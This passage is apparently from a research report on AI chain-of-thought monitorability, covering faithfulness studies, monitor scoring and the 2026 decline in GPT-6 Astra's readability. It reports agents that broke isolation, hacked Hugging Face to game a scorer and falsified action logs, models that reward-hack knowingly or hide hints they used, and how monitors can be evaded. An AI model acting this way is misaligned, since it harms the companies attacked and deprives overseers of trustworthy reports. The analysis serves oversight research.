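The gap between these lines gives another rough estimate of how much earlier the capabilities arrived. When o1-preview came out, the line for reasoning models was about 4.7 points above the line for older models. The older models' line rose slightly over six points a year, so they would have needed about nine months to catch up. By February 2025 the gap was 8.3 points, or about 16 months. If the older models' line had continued unchanged until September 2026, the gap would have been about 20 points, or three years.

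The first two figures agree well with the range from compute-equivalent gains. The third is much less trustworthy. In early 2025, companies stopped putting their main effort into models without reasoning, and Epoch counts every later model as a reasoning model. If reasoning models had not existed, companies would have put the same researchers and computers to other work, and the slower line would probably have risen faster than its extension.

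### What else changed

The timing alone doesn't show that written reasoning caused the acceleration. Steady growth in compute and steady improvement in methods can't explain a change of pace, so any rival explanation must involve something else that changed in 2024. Epoch AI names three changes that came within a few months of each other: developers used more computation while models answered, they relied more heavily on reinforcement learning, and models began to write long chains of thought.

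Two of these are hard to separate, since a model uses most of the extra computation to write a longer chain. But reinforcement learning can also teach a model to use software tools or fix programs, and it might have improved those skills considerably even with short chains. In WeirdML, Epoch's fourth measure, a model has five attempts to write machine-learning code without outside tools. Progress on WeirdML did not speed up, as it should have if writing long chains were enough to make progress faster everywhere. Epoch suggests that companies had not aimed their reinforcement learning at tasks of this kind, but notes that a change would be hard to detect with only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

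The measures may exaggerate the change. The three that sped up mostly test mathematics and programming, where companies concentrated their training. They also cover many of the same models and test similar skills, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three unrelated measures. On the capabilities index, the size of a point depends on a statistical model, so a rise from 150 to 155 may not represent the same improvement as a rise from 125 to 130.

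The success of reasoning models also attracted investment, which paid for more compute and researchers, and AI tools have since taken over much of the companies' own programming. Part of the rapid progress in 2026 may come from this investment and automation, which makes the speed-up harder to estimate. These changes could be counted as indirect effects of reasoning models, but any comparable success would have led to them.

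Even if reasoning models caused all of the acceleration, prompting research would be responsible only for the part that depended on finding the method early. Wei's paper did not bring forward the other things that o1 and R1 needed, such as compute and strong base models.

### A defensible range

The evidence supports only broad estimates, which depend on how much research one imagines away:

| Without this research | Likely delay to reasoning models | Main grounds |
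|---|---|---|
| Wei's paper alone | 0 to 6 months | Similar papers came two months before and two months after |
| All the prompting research of 2020 to 2022 | A few months to about 18 months | Gaps of up to 16 months between discoveries, but also other routes through reinforcement learning and tools |
| OpenAI's work on o1 | 4 to 18 months | DeepSeek followed within 130 days, but it had o1 as proof that the approach worked |

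Without any prompting research, these capabilities would most likely have arrived six months to a year later. The 18 months between the players' posts and Wei's paper count against an estimate near zero. A delay of several years would mean that every well-funded company had overlooked a method that amateurs found almost at once. Epoch's index has recently risen 14 points a year, so six months equals about seven points, slightly more than the difference between OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025).

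The estimates apply mainly to mathematics, programming and similar work. Written steps never helped much with tasks such as recalling facts, so the research did little to make those capabilities arrive earlier.

The companies could provide better evidence by publishing when they began training models to reason and what gave them the idea. That would show whether DeepSeek or Google was already working towards reasoning models before September 2024. Davidson and colleagues recommend measuring compute-equivalent gains in controlled experiments on models from one family that differ only in the technique. Experiments on reasoning models would also need to give both versions the same amount of computation at answer time. If a base model trained only on text from before 2020 readily learned to write out steps when rewarded for right answers, the estimated speed-up from the whole body of research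 would fall towards a few months.

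## How much a chain of thought reveals

Suppose a model is doing a programming exercise, and a comment in one of the files lists the outputs that the tests expect. The model writes "this is too slow, so I'll just return 4, 9 and 16", without saying that it got the numbers from the comment. Its chain of thought is unfaithful, because it omits a hint that the model used. But a reader can see that the model is about to cheat on the tests, so the chain is monitorable in this respect.

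Monitorability depends on the monitor (a person or, more often, another model that reads the chain) as well as on the model that writes the chain. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) give the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. The omission makes the chain slightly unfaithful, but a monitor that knows the fact can still follow the working. A chain could also record every step in jargon that no monitor understands. The researchers care about faithfulness only as far as it affects monitoring, and they think faithfulness may be impossible to measure.

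Other researchers had first tried to measure faithfulness, and many people took their results to mean that chains of thought were useless for oversight.

### Changing the chain to see whether the answer changes

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) added misleading features to the prompts for a set of hard reasoning tasks. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), a later study of the same problem, gives two examples of such features: a pattern in how the prompt labelled the answers, and a claim that an authority favoured one of them. The features changed the models' answers, but the chains gave other reasons. As a forum post, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, explains, if the question shaped the answer only through the chain, a feature that no chain mentioned should have made no difference. Since the features did change the answers, the answers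 did not depend on the written reasoning alone.

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, altered the chains themselves. Tamera Lanham had proposed overseeing models through their written reasoning the year before, and this work tested whether models relied on it. A model with 175 billion weights wrote 100 chains for each question from eight multiple-choice tests. The chains were short, with four sentences on average. The researchers then made four kinds of change:

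- They cut the chain off after each sentence and asked for an answer.
- They put a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there.
- They replaced the chain with rows of dots.
- They had a model reword the chain without seeing the question.

If cutting the chain short leaves the answer the same, the model had probably settled on it before writing the rest. The tests differed greatly in this respect:

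| Test | Score without a chain | Score with a chain | Answers that changed when the chain was cut short (average over all cuts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 44% |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 26% |
| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 68% | 71% | 12% |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 96% | 96% | 2% |

Inserting mistakes into the reasoning gave a similar ranking of tasks. One algebra question required the model to find 24% of 30%, which is 7.2%. When the researchers changed the 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6% and then chose 4.67% from the options, so it was clearly using the text. On the easy science questions, the mistakes mostly didn't change its answers, presumably because it could answer without the written reasoning.

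The dots gave no improvement, as Wei and colleagues had also found, and rewording the chain hardly affected accuracy. These results are good news for anyone reading the chains, because they suggest that these models did not benefit from hidden computation during the extra tokens or from information hidden in the wording.

Larger models relied on their chains less. On seven of the eight tests, a version with 13 billion weights changed its answer after writing a chain more often than the version with 175 billion did. Larger models also relied on their chains less when doing addition, and every model relied on its chain less for easier sums. A chain is therefore likely to be more informative when the task is hard for the model.

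Lanham and colleagues could not observe the model's real reasoning, so they could only rule out particular ways a chain could be misleading. A chain may accurately describe the reasons for an answer without affecting it, or leave out something important even though it does affect the answer. They also tested ordinary models prompted to reason. Reasoning models write far longer chains, and the erasure experiments by He and colleagues showed that these models depend heavily on their chains in competition mathematics.

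### Hints that models use and don't mention

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours answer A. When the hint changed a model's answer to the one it suggested, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint. According to Young, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it. Reinforcement learning on final answers raised the rates somewhat before they levelled off. When such training taught models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

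Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. He used 498 questions and always hinted at a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times, and their chains acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for one model to 89.9% for another, with little relation to size. It also depended on the hint:

| What the hint claimed | Chains that acknowledged it |
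|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question list this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Somebody found this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

Models mentioned hints that involved rule-breaking more often than hints that involved social pressure. That is encouraging for an overseer who mainly wants to catch rule-breaking, although the rule-breaking hints may have been harder to leave unmentioned.

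How often a model acknowledges a hint depends partly on how the acknowledgements are measured. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 74.8% of the time in Young's experiment, nearly twice the rate that Chen and colleagues had found. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements, and that the model may have changed. Within his study, a second way of judging the same chains raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%.

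Comparisons using a single method are more reliable. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* (Meek, Sprejer and colleagues, 2025) compared reasoning models with ordinary chat models. When given a hint from an unethical source, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 43.8 percentage points higher on monitorability than its predecessor, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 32.8 points higher than DeepSeek-V3. So, at least for these hints, reinforcement learning had not made chains of thought less open than prompted ones, which supports Korbak and colleagues' view over Demski's.

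Tests of this kind may become harder to run. Anthropic has reported that Claude Opus 4 used the hints much less often than earlier models, which leaves fewer cases to examine. A post called *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* argues that the tests are still usable.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the whole approach, arguing that omitting a hint is not enough to make a chain unfaithful. Counting every omission as unfaithful assumes that a network's computation could be written out neatly as a series of steps. Chains may well leave things out because they are much shorter than the computation behind them.

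### When the model needs the chain

METR, the organisation that measures AI time horizons, replied to the faithfulness studies in August 2025 with *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*. METR accepted that people can't take everything in a chain at face value, but asked whether chains contain enough information for monitoring. Lanham was one of the paper's five authors.

METR began by repeating an earlier hint test from Anthropic and found two problems with it. The questions were multiple-choice, so a model could reach the right answer without using the hint. When METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 198 hard science questions twice without hints, the model corrected 16 of its 52 wrong answers on the second attempt. Anyone who attributed such corrections to a hint would wrongly judge those chains of thought unfaithful. The hints were also so simple that the model could understand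 them immediately, without needing to write about them.

METR therefore built a different test:

1. It collected 199 hard mathematics problems with whole-number answers, which are almost impossible to guess, and used only those that a model got wrong in ten out of ten attempts.
2. It wrote 131 clues to the answers. Some stated the answer outright, while others required a calculation or a short puzzle.
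3. It measured how often each model could solve a clue when it had to answer immediately. If the model succeeded no more than 1% of the time, METR classed the clue as one that required a chain of thought.
4. It gave the models the problems with the clues and read the chains that led to right answers.

METR also used a looser standard of faithfulness, under which a chain passed if it mentioned the clue or showed the main steps of working it out. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", and the model writes that it dreamed it should multiply 8 by 2 and then add 7. The chain gives a false source for the sum, but it passes because a reader can see the calculation.

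Among 21,272 runs in which the model needed a chain of thought to use the clue, METR found only three in which the chain plausibly failed to show the model's working. When METR instead required the chain to mention the clue explicitly, the models often failed, even on complex clues.

METR then gave OpenAI's o3 the problem, the chain and the answer, but not the prompt, and asked it to judge whether a model had used a clue. It correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that used one and 96.2% of those that didn't. It still identified about 99% of the runs that used a clue when the clue was simple enough to use without a chain. In such cases the model may never mention the clue, but a chain that fails to solve a problem and then states the right answer still looks suspicious.

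These error rates would matter a great deal if misbehaviour were rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 runs involve cheating. A monitor this accurate would catch about 99 of them but would also flag about 3,800 runs with no cheating, so only about one flag in 39 would be correct. Somebody would have to check the flagged runs, perhaps with a slower and more careful monitor.

METR's test was also artificial. The prompts pushed the models to use the clues, and the runs with and without clues came from different kinds of prompt, which may have made the runs easier to tell apart. METR calls clue use a "rather strained" stand-in for dangerous behaviour. It expects chains to reveal complex plans, such as sabotage, but not necessarily simple behaviour, such as bias against a job applicant or agreeing with a user to please them. The low rate at which Young's models acknowledged the professor's opinion fits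 this prediction.

### Scoring what a monitor can tell

In December 2025 OpenAI tried to measure monitorability across many more situations. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) summarises a study by Guan and colleagues that used 13 evaluations in 24 environments. The evaluations are of three kinds:

- **Intervention.** The researchers change something in the prompt, such as adding a hint, and test whether a monitor can tell from the chain that it affected the model's behaviour.
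- **Process.** The model solves a problem that has only a few possible solutions, which experts have listed. The monitor has to work out which steps the model took.
- **Outcome property.** The researchers can check some fact about the result, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. The monitor has to predict this from the model's reasoning or actions.

The score, called g-mean², is the true positive rate multiplied by the true negative rate. The true positive rate is the share of runs with the behaviour that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of runs without it that the monitor clears. If a monitor flags 80 of 100 cheating runs and clears 90 of 100 honest ones, its score is

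0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

Multiplying the rates prevents a monitor from scoring well by always giving the same verdict. If five runs in 100 involve cheating, a monitor that flags nothing is right 95% of the time but scores 0 × 1 = 0. One that flags everything also scores 0, and one that tosses a coin scores about 0.25. METR's detector would score about 0.96 on its own test.

For interventions, the researchers run each problem many times with and without the change. Suppose a model gives a certain wrong answer in 20% of runs without a hint and 70% with it. The hint added 50 percentage points, so it accounts for about five in seven of the wrong answers in the runs with the hint. The model would probably have given the rest anyway. The score allows for those answers, which deals with METR's complaint about models that change their answers by chance.

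Chance also affected the scores, because the researchers kept only the problems on which the intervention seemed to have an effect, and with 30 runs of each version, some of those effects were noise. In one evaluation, which tested whether monitors could tell that a model was deliberately underperforming, monitorability appeared to fall late in training. Guan and colleagues later found that the model had almost stopped underperforming, so the monitor had little to detect. They now use about 60% of the runs to choose the problems and the rest to calculate the score. With this correction, too few real cases remain late in training to report a result.

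OpenAI's main finding was that a monitor reading the chain did much better, in almost every setting, than one reading only the model's actions and final answer. Most of the leading reasoning models it tested were fairly monitorable. OpenAI singles out one exception, a test of whether the chain reveals that a model is trying to please the user, on which monitorability was very low. Young and METR found or expected chains to be least informative in much the same kind of case.

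Longer chains of thought were easier to monitor. Monitors did better when they were more capable or reasoned for longer, and the extra reasoning helped more when they could read the chain. In another experiment, the researchers asked the model a follow-up question after it had answered, such as whether it had done "something sketchy". Reading the model's new chain of thought improved monitoring further, while reading only its reply helped less.

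In two large training runs, reinforcement learning did little to reduce monitorability and increased it somewhat in the early steps. But these results are for models from 2025, and monitorability has since fallen in some leading models.

### The price of a longer chain

OpenAI also trained models whose pretraining computation varied a hundredfold, then trained all of them to reason. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could often match the ability of a larger one that reasoned briefly, and the smaller model was easier to monitor. This supports Christiano's argument for relying more on written steps and less on larger models, though OpenAI tested only one part of that argument.

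The smaller model can still cost more to run. The computation per token is roughly proportional to the number of weights, so made-up figures can show the trade:

| Model | Weights | Tokens written | Relative computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, brief reasoning | 100 billion | 1,000 | 1 |
| Small, long reasoning | 20 billion | 10,000 | 2 |

Here the company pays twice as much for an answer of similar quality, and its users probably wait longer. OpenAI calls this a "monitorability tax", and uses the same term for the slight loss of ability that may come with choosing the smaller model. It is a form of alignment tax, and companies may be unwilling to accept it.

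This is weaker evidence than the comparison of chains with actions. OpenAI trained each model only once, and one of them did not fit the trend. It also measured ability only on mathematics, science and programming tasks similar to those used in training, so the smaller models might fall further behind on unfamiliar tasks.

### Catching cheating in training

Guan and colleagues report that OpenAI already uses readable reasoning to detect reward hacking and other misbehaviour, both in its leading reasoning models and among the agents it runs internally. The reasoning helps because a suspicious action can have an innocent explanation. A program that returns a fixed number might be a temporary placeholder, a misunderstanding or an attempt to fool the tests. If the model has written that the tests check only that number, the developers know which it is and can fix the tests before training rewards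 the trick thousands of times.

The right remedy for reward hacking depends on whether the model intended it. METR concluded in its *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) that the models it had caught reward hacking knew that users did not want this and did it anyway. Clearer instructions might help a model that has misunderstood its task, but they are unlikely to be enough for one that cheats knowingly.

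### Reconstructing the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, chains of thought helped people understand a much more serious event. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws, and had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks. Agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to communicate, and hundreds of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

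Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on controlling AI, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack.

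A log of actions could show the break-in but not explain it. From the agents' reasoning and messages, the investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could make it pass impossible tasks, rather than to steal the answers, as one might guess. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined because they thought it would help the group and because they were generally inclined to help one another. Teaching agents that such attacks are wrong would therefore not be enough to prevent them if the agents already know it.

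The chains of thought were in one respect more trustworthy than the record of actions. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified the record of their actions, though only on a small scale. The investigators saw no sign that the agents wanted to falsify their reasoning in the same way. However, one agent wondered whether anyone was recording its thoughts, and agents that expect people to read their reasoning might behave differently.

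There was far too much text for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI models to analyse it. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Greenblatt as saying that this analysis was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. Fortune concludes that having AI models monitor chains of thought may not be an effective defence. The criticism is partly fair, since any company with many agents will have to use AI monitors. But explaining what hundreds of agents did over several days is much harder than noticing that one of them is planning a break-in. METR's detector did well at a task closer to noticing such a plan, though under much easier conditions.

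Readable reasoning did not prevent the attack. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, report OpenAI's claim that its chain-of-thought monitoring, which was not running at the time, would probably have caught the agents. The claim is plausible because the agents reasoned so openly, but it comes from the company whose safeguards failed. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI plans more monitoring of this kind. By late August the company said it was already examining its agents' chains much more closely, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

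### Who can read the raw text

The public learned about the agents' reasoning mainly from the outside investigators. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary on LessWrong, criticizes OpenAI's own report for quoting almost none of it.

OpenAI has hidden raw chains from ordinary users since it released o1. Like other leading developers, it shows them summaries instead, so the main readers of the raw chains are the developers and their automatic monitors. Davies and Bearman consider some of the reasons for this legitimate. Competitors could use the raw text to train their own models, and a chain may contain dangerous information that the model leaves out of its answer.

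Some outsiders get access to raw chains of thought by agreement with developers. In early 2026, several developers gave METR access to their internal models, including the raw chains, for a pilot assessment of the risks from leading models. Google DeepMind has said it may share raw chains where an outside check requires them. Davies and Bearman want developers to make such access routine for qualified outsiders, such as governments, accredited researchers and independent evaluators. They want it to include details of a model's design, so that these outsiders can check whether the model still needs to reason in text.

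Without access to the chains of thought, outsiders can't reproduce most of the measurements that developers publish. Davies and Bearman compared the disclosures of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on five points. All three reported fully on how much better a monitor performs when it reads the chain as well as the actions. They reported only partially on outside access, on how readable and faithful the chains are, and on how much harmful behaviour their monitors miss. Their methods also differ, so their results are hard to compare.

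Anyone with enough computing power can run an open-weight model and read everything it writes, which makes these models convenient for independent research. All 12 models Young studied were open-weight. But findings about open-weight models may not apply to the leading companies' models.

A reader can learn much more with access to the chain of thought. In a rough keyword count, Young found that models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their chains but only 28.6% of their final answers. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, mentioned it in 93% of its chains and none of its final answers.

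## Whether readable reasoning will last

In 2025 OpenAI found most leading reasoning models fairly easy to monitor through their chains of thought. In September 2026 it released a flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, and reported that a monitor could learn substantially less from Astra's chain of thought than from earlier models' chains. OpenAI still relies heavily on reading its models' reasoning, but it now expects this to get harder.

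### How the text can lose its value

Written reasoning is a good record of a model's reasoning only while the model needs to write its steps down and uses words in the ordinary way. Better models need to write less because they can do in one pass through their layers what a weaker model had to write out, much as a person who has practised mental arithmetic stops noting down the carries. This can happen without anyone intending it, since developers want models that predict text better, and such models can skip more of the working.

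Training rewards can change the text too. In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Tomek Korbak listed both direct pressure, where developers reward the chain itself, and indirect pressure, where a reward for something else changes the chain as a side effect. Pressure to be brief is common, because every token takes computing time and a company may reward its model for using fewer. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) rewarded GPT-OSS-120B for reaching right answers in fewer tokens, and had another model grade each chain from 0 to 4 on how completely and clearly it showed the reasoning. After 200 training steps, the average grade on a set of hard science questions had fallen from 3.79 to 3.48, which means the chains were still mostly readable but somewhat less useful to a monitor.

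Training data may also matter. The web now contains a lot of text written by models, and companies generate more for training. A model can learn from this text how other models reason and that laboratories read their reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the system card in which OpenAI reported its tests of Astra, criticises OpenAI for not considering this as a cause of the decline.

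### Recurrent depth

Developers can also change the network so that more of the reasoning happens between one token and the next. An ordinary transformer sends each token through its layers once and then writes the next token. A transformer with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, uses some of its layers again before it writes anything. In outline:

1. A token enters the network as a list of numbers and passes through the layers in order.
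2. At a certain layer, the network sends the result back to an earlier layer instead of onwards.
3. The layers in between process it a second time, and in some designs more often.
4. The result goes on through any remaining layers, and the model writes its next token.

According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* (2026), a model that runs 100 layers twice might reason nearly as well as one with 200 layers, and it is cheaper to run because it needs less memory.

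The effect on monitoring follows from Scott Alexander's example of a plan that takes 1,000 layers of processing in a row. If a model has L layers and goes through all of them r times per token, it has to write down its progress

⌈1,000 / (L × r)⌉ − 1

times before it finishes the plan, where the brackets mean rounding up. For a model with 100 layers:

| Passes through the layers per token | Layers of processing per token | Times the model must write before finishing |
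|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 9 |
| 2 | 200 | 4 |
| 4 | 400 | 2 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0 |

This is a simplification, since a repeated layer is probably a little less useful than a new one. But it shows that a small amount of looping removes a good part of the text, and a large amount could remove all of it.

A looped model still has to turn its work into a word after a fixed number of passes, so it does not reason entirely in vectors (what researchers often call neuralese). Some readers missed this distinction when The Information reported in September that Astra used recurrent depth. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, Astra uses only a small amount of recurrent depth, and OpenAI believes the harm to monitoring has so far been minimal.

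### What models can do without writing

A model's no-CoT capability is what it can do when it must answer without writing any intermediate steps. This sets a lower bound on how much reasoning a monitor could miss. The broadest measurement is a 2026 study by researchers from Redwood Research and other groups. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff report that the team tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, programming, factual knowledge, tool use and some safety-related topics. Prompts and output format restrictions kept the models from writing any reasoning before they answered.

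The team estimated how long each question would take a person with a calculator, pencil and paper. It then fitted a curve for the chance p that a model answers correctly a question that takes a person t minutes:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b ln t)))

The fit gives each model its own a and b. The chance is one half when ln t = a/b, so the model's 50% time horizon is e^(a/b) minutes.

For GPT-5.5 the horizon was about three minutes. It had doubled every 373 days since 2019, with an uncertainty range of 167 to 691 days. As a check, the team also measured each question's difficulty by the smallest number of tokens that o3-mini, an older OpenAI reasoning model, needed to solve it. By that measure, GPT-5.5 could solve questions without writing out its reasoning that took o3-mini about 1,500 tokens, and this figure had doubled every 437 days.

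The human times are the weakest part of the method. The team had measured times for some benchmarks and ran small trials for others, but a Claude model estimated the rest. The trend was much the same when the team used only questions with measured times. Some questions also tested recall, so the horizon does not measure reasoning alone. The figure may also be too low, because reasoning models do not normally answer at once and might do better with different prompts.

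Ward and colleagues think three minutes' worth of reasoning may be enough for a single decision, such as whether to comply with an instruction, but probably not for a complex long-term plan. If the trend continues, the horizon without written reasoning will reach about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 by 2030. METR's researchers had found that the horizon for software tasks done with written reasoning was growing much faster, doubling every 182 days. At those rates, the horizon with written reasoning would grow about 1,000-fold in five years, and the horizon without it about 30-fold. By these figures, models were becoming more dependent on written reasoning for their hardest work, even as they improved without it.

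Astra may have broken this pattern. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, estimated Astra's no-CoT horizon on mathematics before the model's release. *Astra is hard to monitor* reads the institute's chart as showing about 30 minutes, compared with the five to nine that Astra's general ability would have suggested. At the rate Ward and colleagues found, the horizon would take 1.8 years to grow from nine minutes to 30, and 2.6 years to grow from five to 30.

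But the institute warned that contamination, meaning test questions in the training data, may have inflated the estimate. The institute also had little time for the test and could not finish testing how well monitors work when Astra acts as an agent. Outsiders would find the result hard to check because OpenAI has not released the setting that turns off Astra's reasoning.

Understanding AI also quotes an independent finding that Astra's odds of doing a reasoning task without a chain of thought were 8.6 times those of the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If Fable 5.1 succeeded on 20% of a set of tasks, its odds would be 0.25 and Astra's would be 2.15, which is a success rate of about 68%. So there probably was a large jump, though the figure of 30 minutes deserves little trust.

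### From March to November 2026

OpenAI had been much more optimistic in March, when its *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* introduced a measure called controllability. The researchers gave 13 reasoning models problems from existing benchmarks, each with an instruction about the chain of thought, such as to write only in lowercase letters. A model's score is the share of chains in which it complied. A low score is reassuring because a model that can't shape its chain when asked probably can't do so to mislead a reader either.

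Current frontier models scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports a higher maximum, 36.1%, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was a year old by then and presumably not counted as current. The same models followed such instructions far more often in their final answers. One of them, told to avoid the word "XOR", wrote in its chain of thought that it had used the word, then used it four more times.

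Larger models had somewhat more control, but control fell the longer a model reasoned. Reinforcement learning also reduced it. One small open model's score fell more than tenfold during training on mathematics. OpenAI said it did not know why control was so low or whether it would stay low, and proposed the test as an early warning.

The warning came within six months. In chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instructions 60.9% of the time, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* (2026), a report on the system card. GPT-5.5 Thinking had followed them 1.7% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%. Comparing chains of similar length matters because control falls as chains get longer.

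OpenAI also directly tested monitors that read only the chain, only the model's actions and outputs, or everything. Those that read only the chain did worse with Astra than with earlier models, partly because Astra writes less. Korbak, then at OpenAI, stressed that the monitors the company uses in practice read both chains and actions and still worked reliably. When Astra had to work on an extra mathematics problem that needed written steps, such a monitor always detected the extra work. This suggests that hard reasoning was still visible in the text.

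Even so, OpenAI wrote that similar declines in future models would soon leave it with "significantly reduced confidence" in detecting many kinds of misbehaviour. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that confidence should already be lower, because part of OpenAI's evidence that Astra behaves well comes from reading its chains. For example, Financial Express reports that Astra set off about half as many serious warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks. Astra may have misbehaved half as often, or it may have misbehaved just as often while the monitor caught half as much. Monitoring actions makes the second explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

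In November OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) looked for the causes. It linked no-CoT capability to the model's architecture and to the quality of its pretraining, as measured by perplexity. Perplexity expresses how uncertain a model is about the next token. Over a text of N tokens, it is

perplexity = e^(−(1/N) × Σ ln p_i)

where p_i is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among eight tokens. Base models with lower perplexity turned into models that could reason better without a chain, and some architectural changes had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data, on the other hand, could increase control over the chain.

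This last finding seems to contradict the one from March. The most likely explanation is that the March result on training came from one small model that practised only mathematics, whereas the November study covered OpenAI's own models from GPT-5 to Astra, whose training was far longer and more varied. If so, the reassuring part of the March result did not hold for the models that matter most.

OpenAI calls both quantities imperfect proxies for monitorability but concludes that together they suggest models are becoming harder to monitor. According to Inc. Russia's summary of the study, models with more control were no better at evading monitors in some tests. A rise from 16% to 61% on the control test therefore does not mean that monitors miss four times as much.

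The next release continued the trend. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the system card for November's models, reports that chain-of-thought monitoring was weaker for GPT-6.2 Astra than for GPT-6 Astra in some tests.

### The dispute over the cause

If models become harder to monitor simply because they are more capable, a company can keep their reasoning readable only by limiting their capability. If the cause is a design choice or a flaw in training, the company can change the design or training and keep most of the capability.

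In OpenAI's September account, Korbak attributed the decline to a jump in intelligence, not to architecture or direct pressure on the chain. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, responded to the concern about recurrent depth by writing that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current leading models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", as Understanding AI quotes him. On this view, looping had not created a radically new capacity for silent thought. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, was also wary of linking looping to hidden reasoning. In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, Raschka (2026) refers to "rumors" that Astra was hiding its reasoning, and asks how looping relates to hidden chains, "or rather, if" it does.

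Pachocki compares Astra with GPT-4, which dates from 2023, but the decline is relative to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model just before Astra. If Sol was shallower than GPT-4, Astra could be within a factor of two of GPT-4 and still much deeper than Sol. A factor of two is not trivial either, since in Alexander's example it cuts the written steps from nine to four.

*Astra is hard to monitor* accepts that capability explains much of the decline in monitorability but argues that something else must have contributed. Monitorability fell further than earlier trends suggested, and apparently nobody had predicted a fall of this size. OpenAI had found in March that reinforcement learning reduced control, but Astra's control increased during training. Astra also had at least one new architectural feature known to reduce the need for text.

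The argument from the trend is weaker than it looks, because pretraining did not improve steadily. In November OpenAI published the perplexity of its base models since GPT-3.5. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a commentary on the figures, notes that they barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then improved quickly from GPT-5.3 onwards. If better pretraining increases what a model can do without writing out its reasoning, one would expect a sudden rise in 2026, which a trend line fitted largely to the slower years would not predict. The perplexity figures are uncertain, because OpenAI used only a small amount of test text, and the researcher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph comes from the way OpenAI measured perplexity.

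Pretraining can't explain everything, though. OpenAI found in November that architecture can add to what a model can do without a chain of thought, and that training and data can increase its control over what it writes. So the two sides were partly explaining different things. Better pretraining is probably the main reason Astra can do more without writing out its reasoning, with some help from looping. Its greater control over the reasoning it does write probably comes from training. OpenAI could settle much of this by training two versions of a model that differ only in whether they loop, and publishing their scores.

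### Leaving the chain alone

The best-known protection for readable reasoning is the rule that developers should not reward or penalise the text of the chain. OpenAI has committed to applying no such pressure directly to its leading reasoning models. But the rule also removes a way to correct chains that are hard to read. A strict version would forbid DeepSeek's reward for keeping R1's reasoning in one language, for instance.

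Some pressure of this kind may be harmless. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* proposes that the effect depends on how a reward on the chain interacts with the reward on the answer. If the reasoning that scores well in the chain also helps the model reach a right answer, training reinforces a useful chain. This framework correctly predicted how monitorable the models would be in experiments with a programming task and a coin-flip tracking task.

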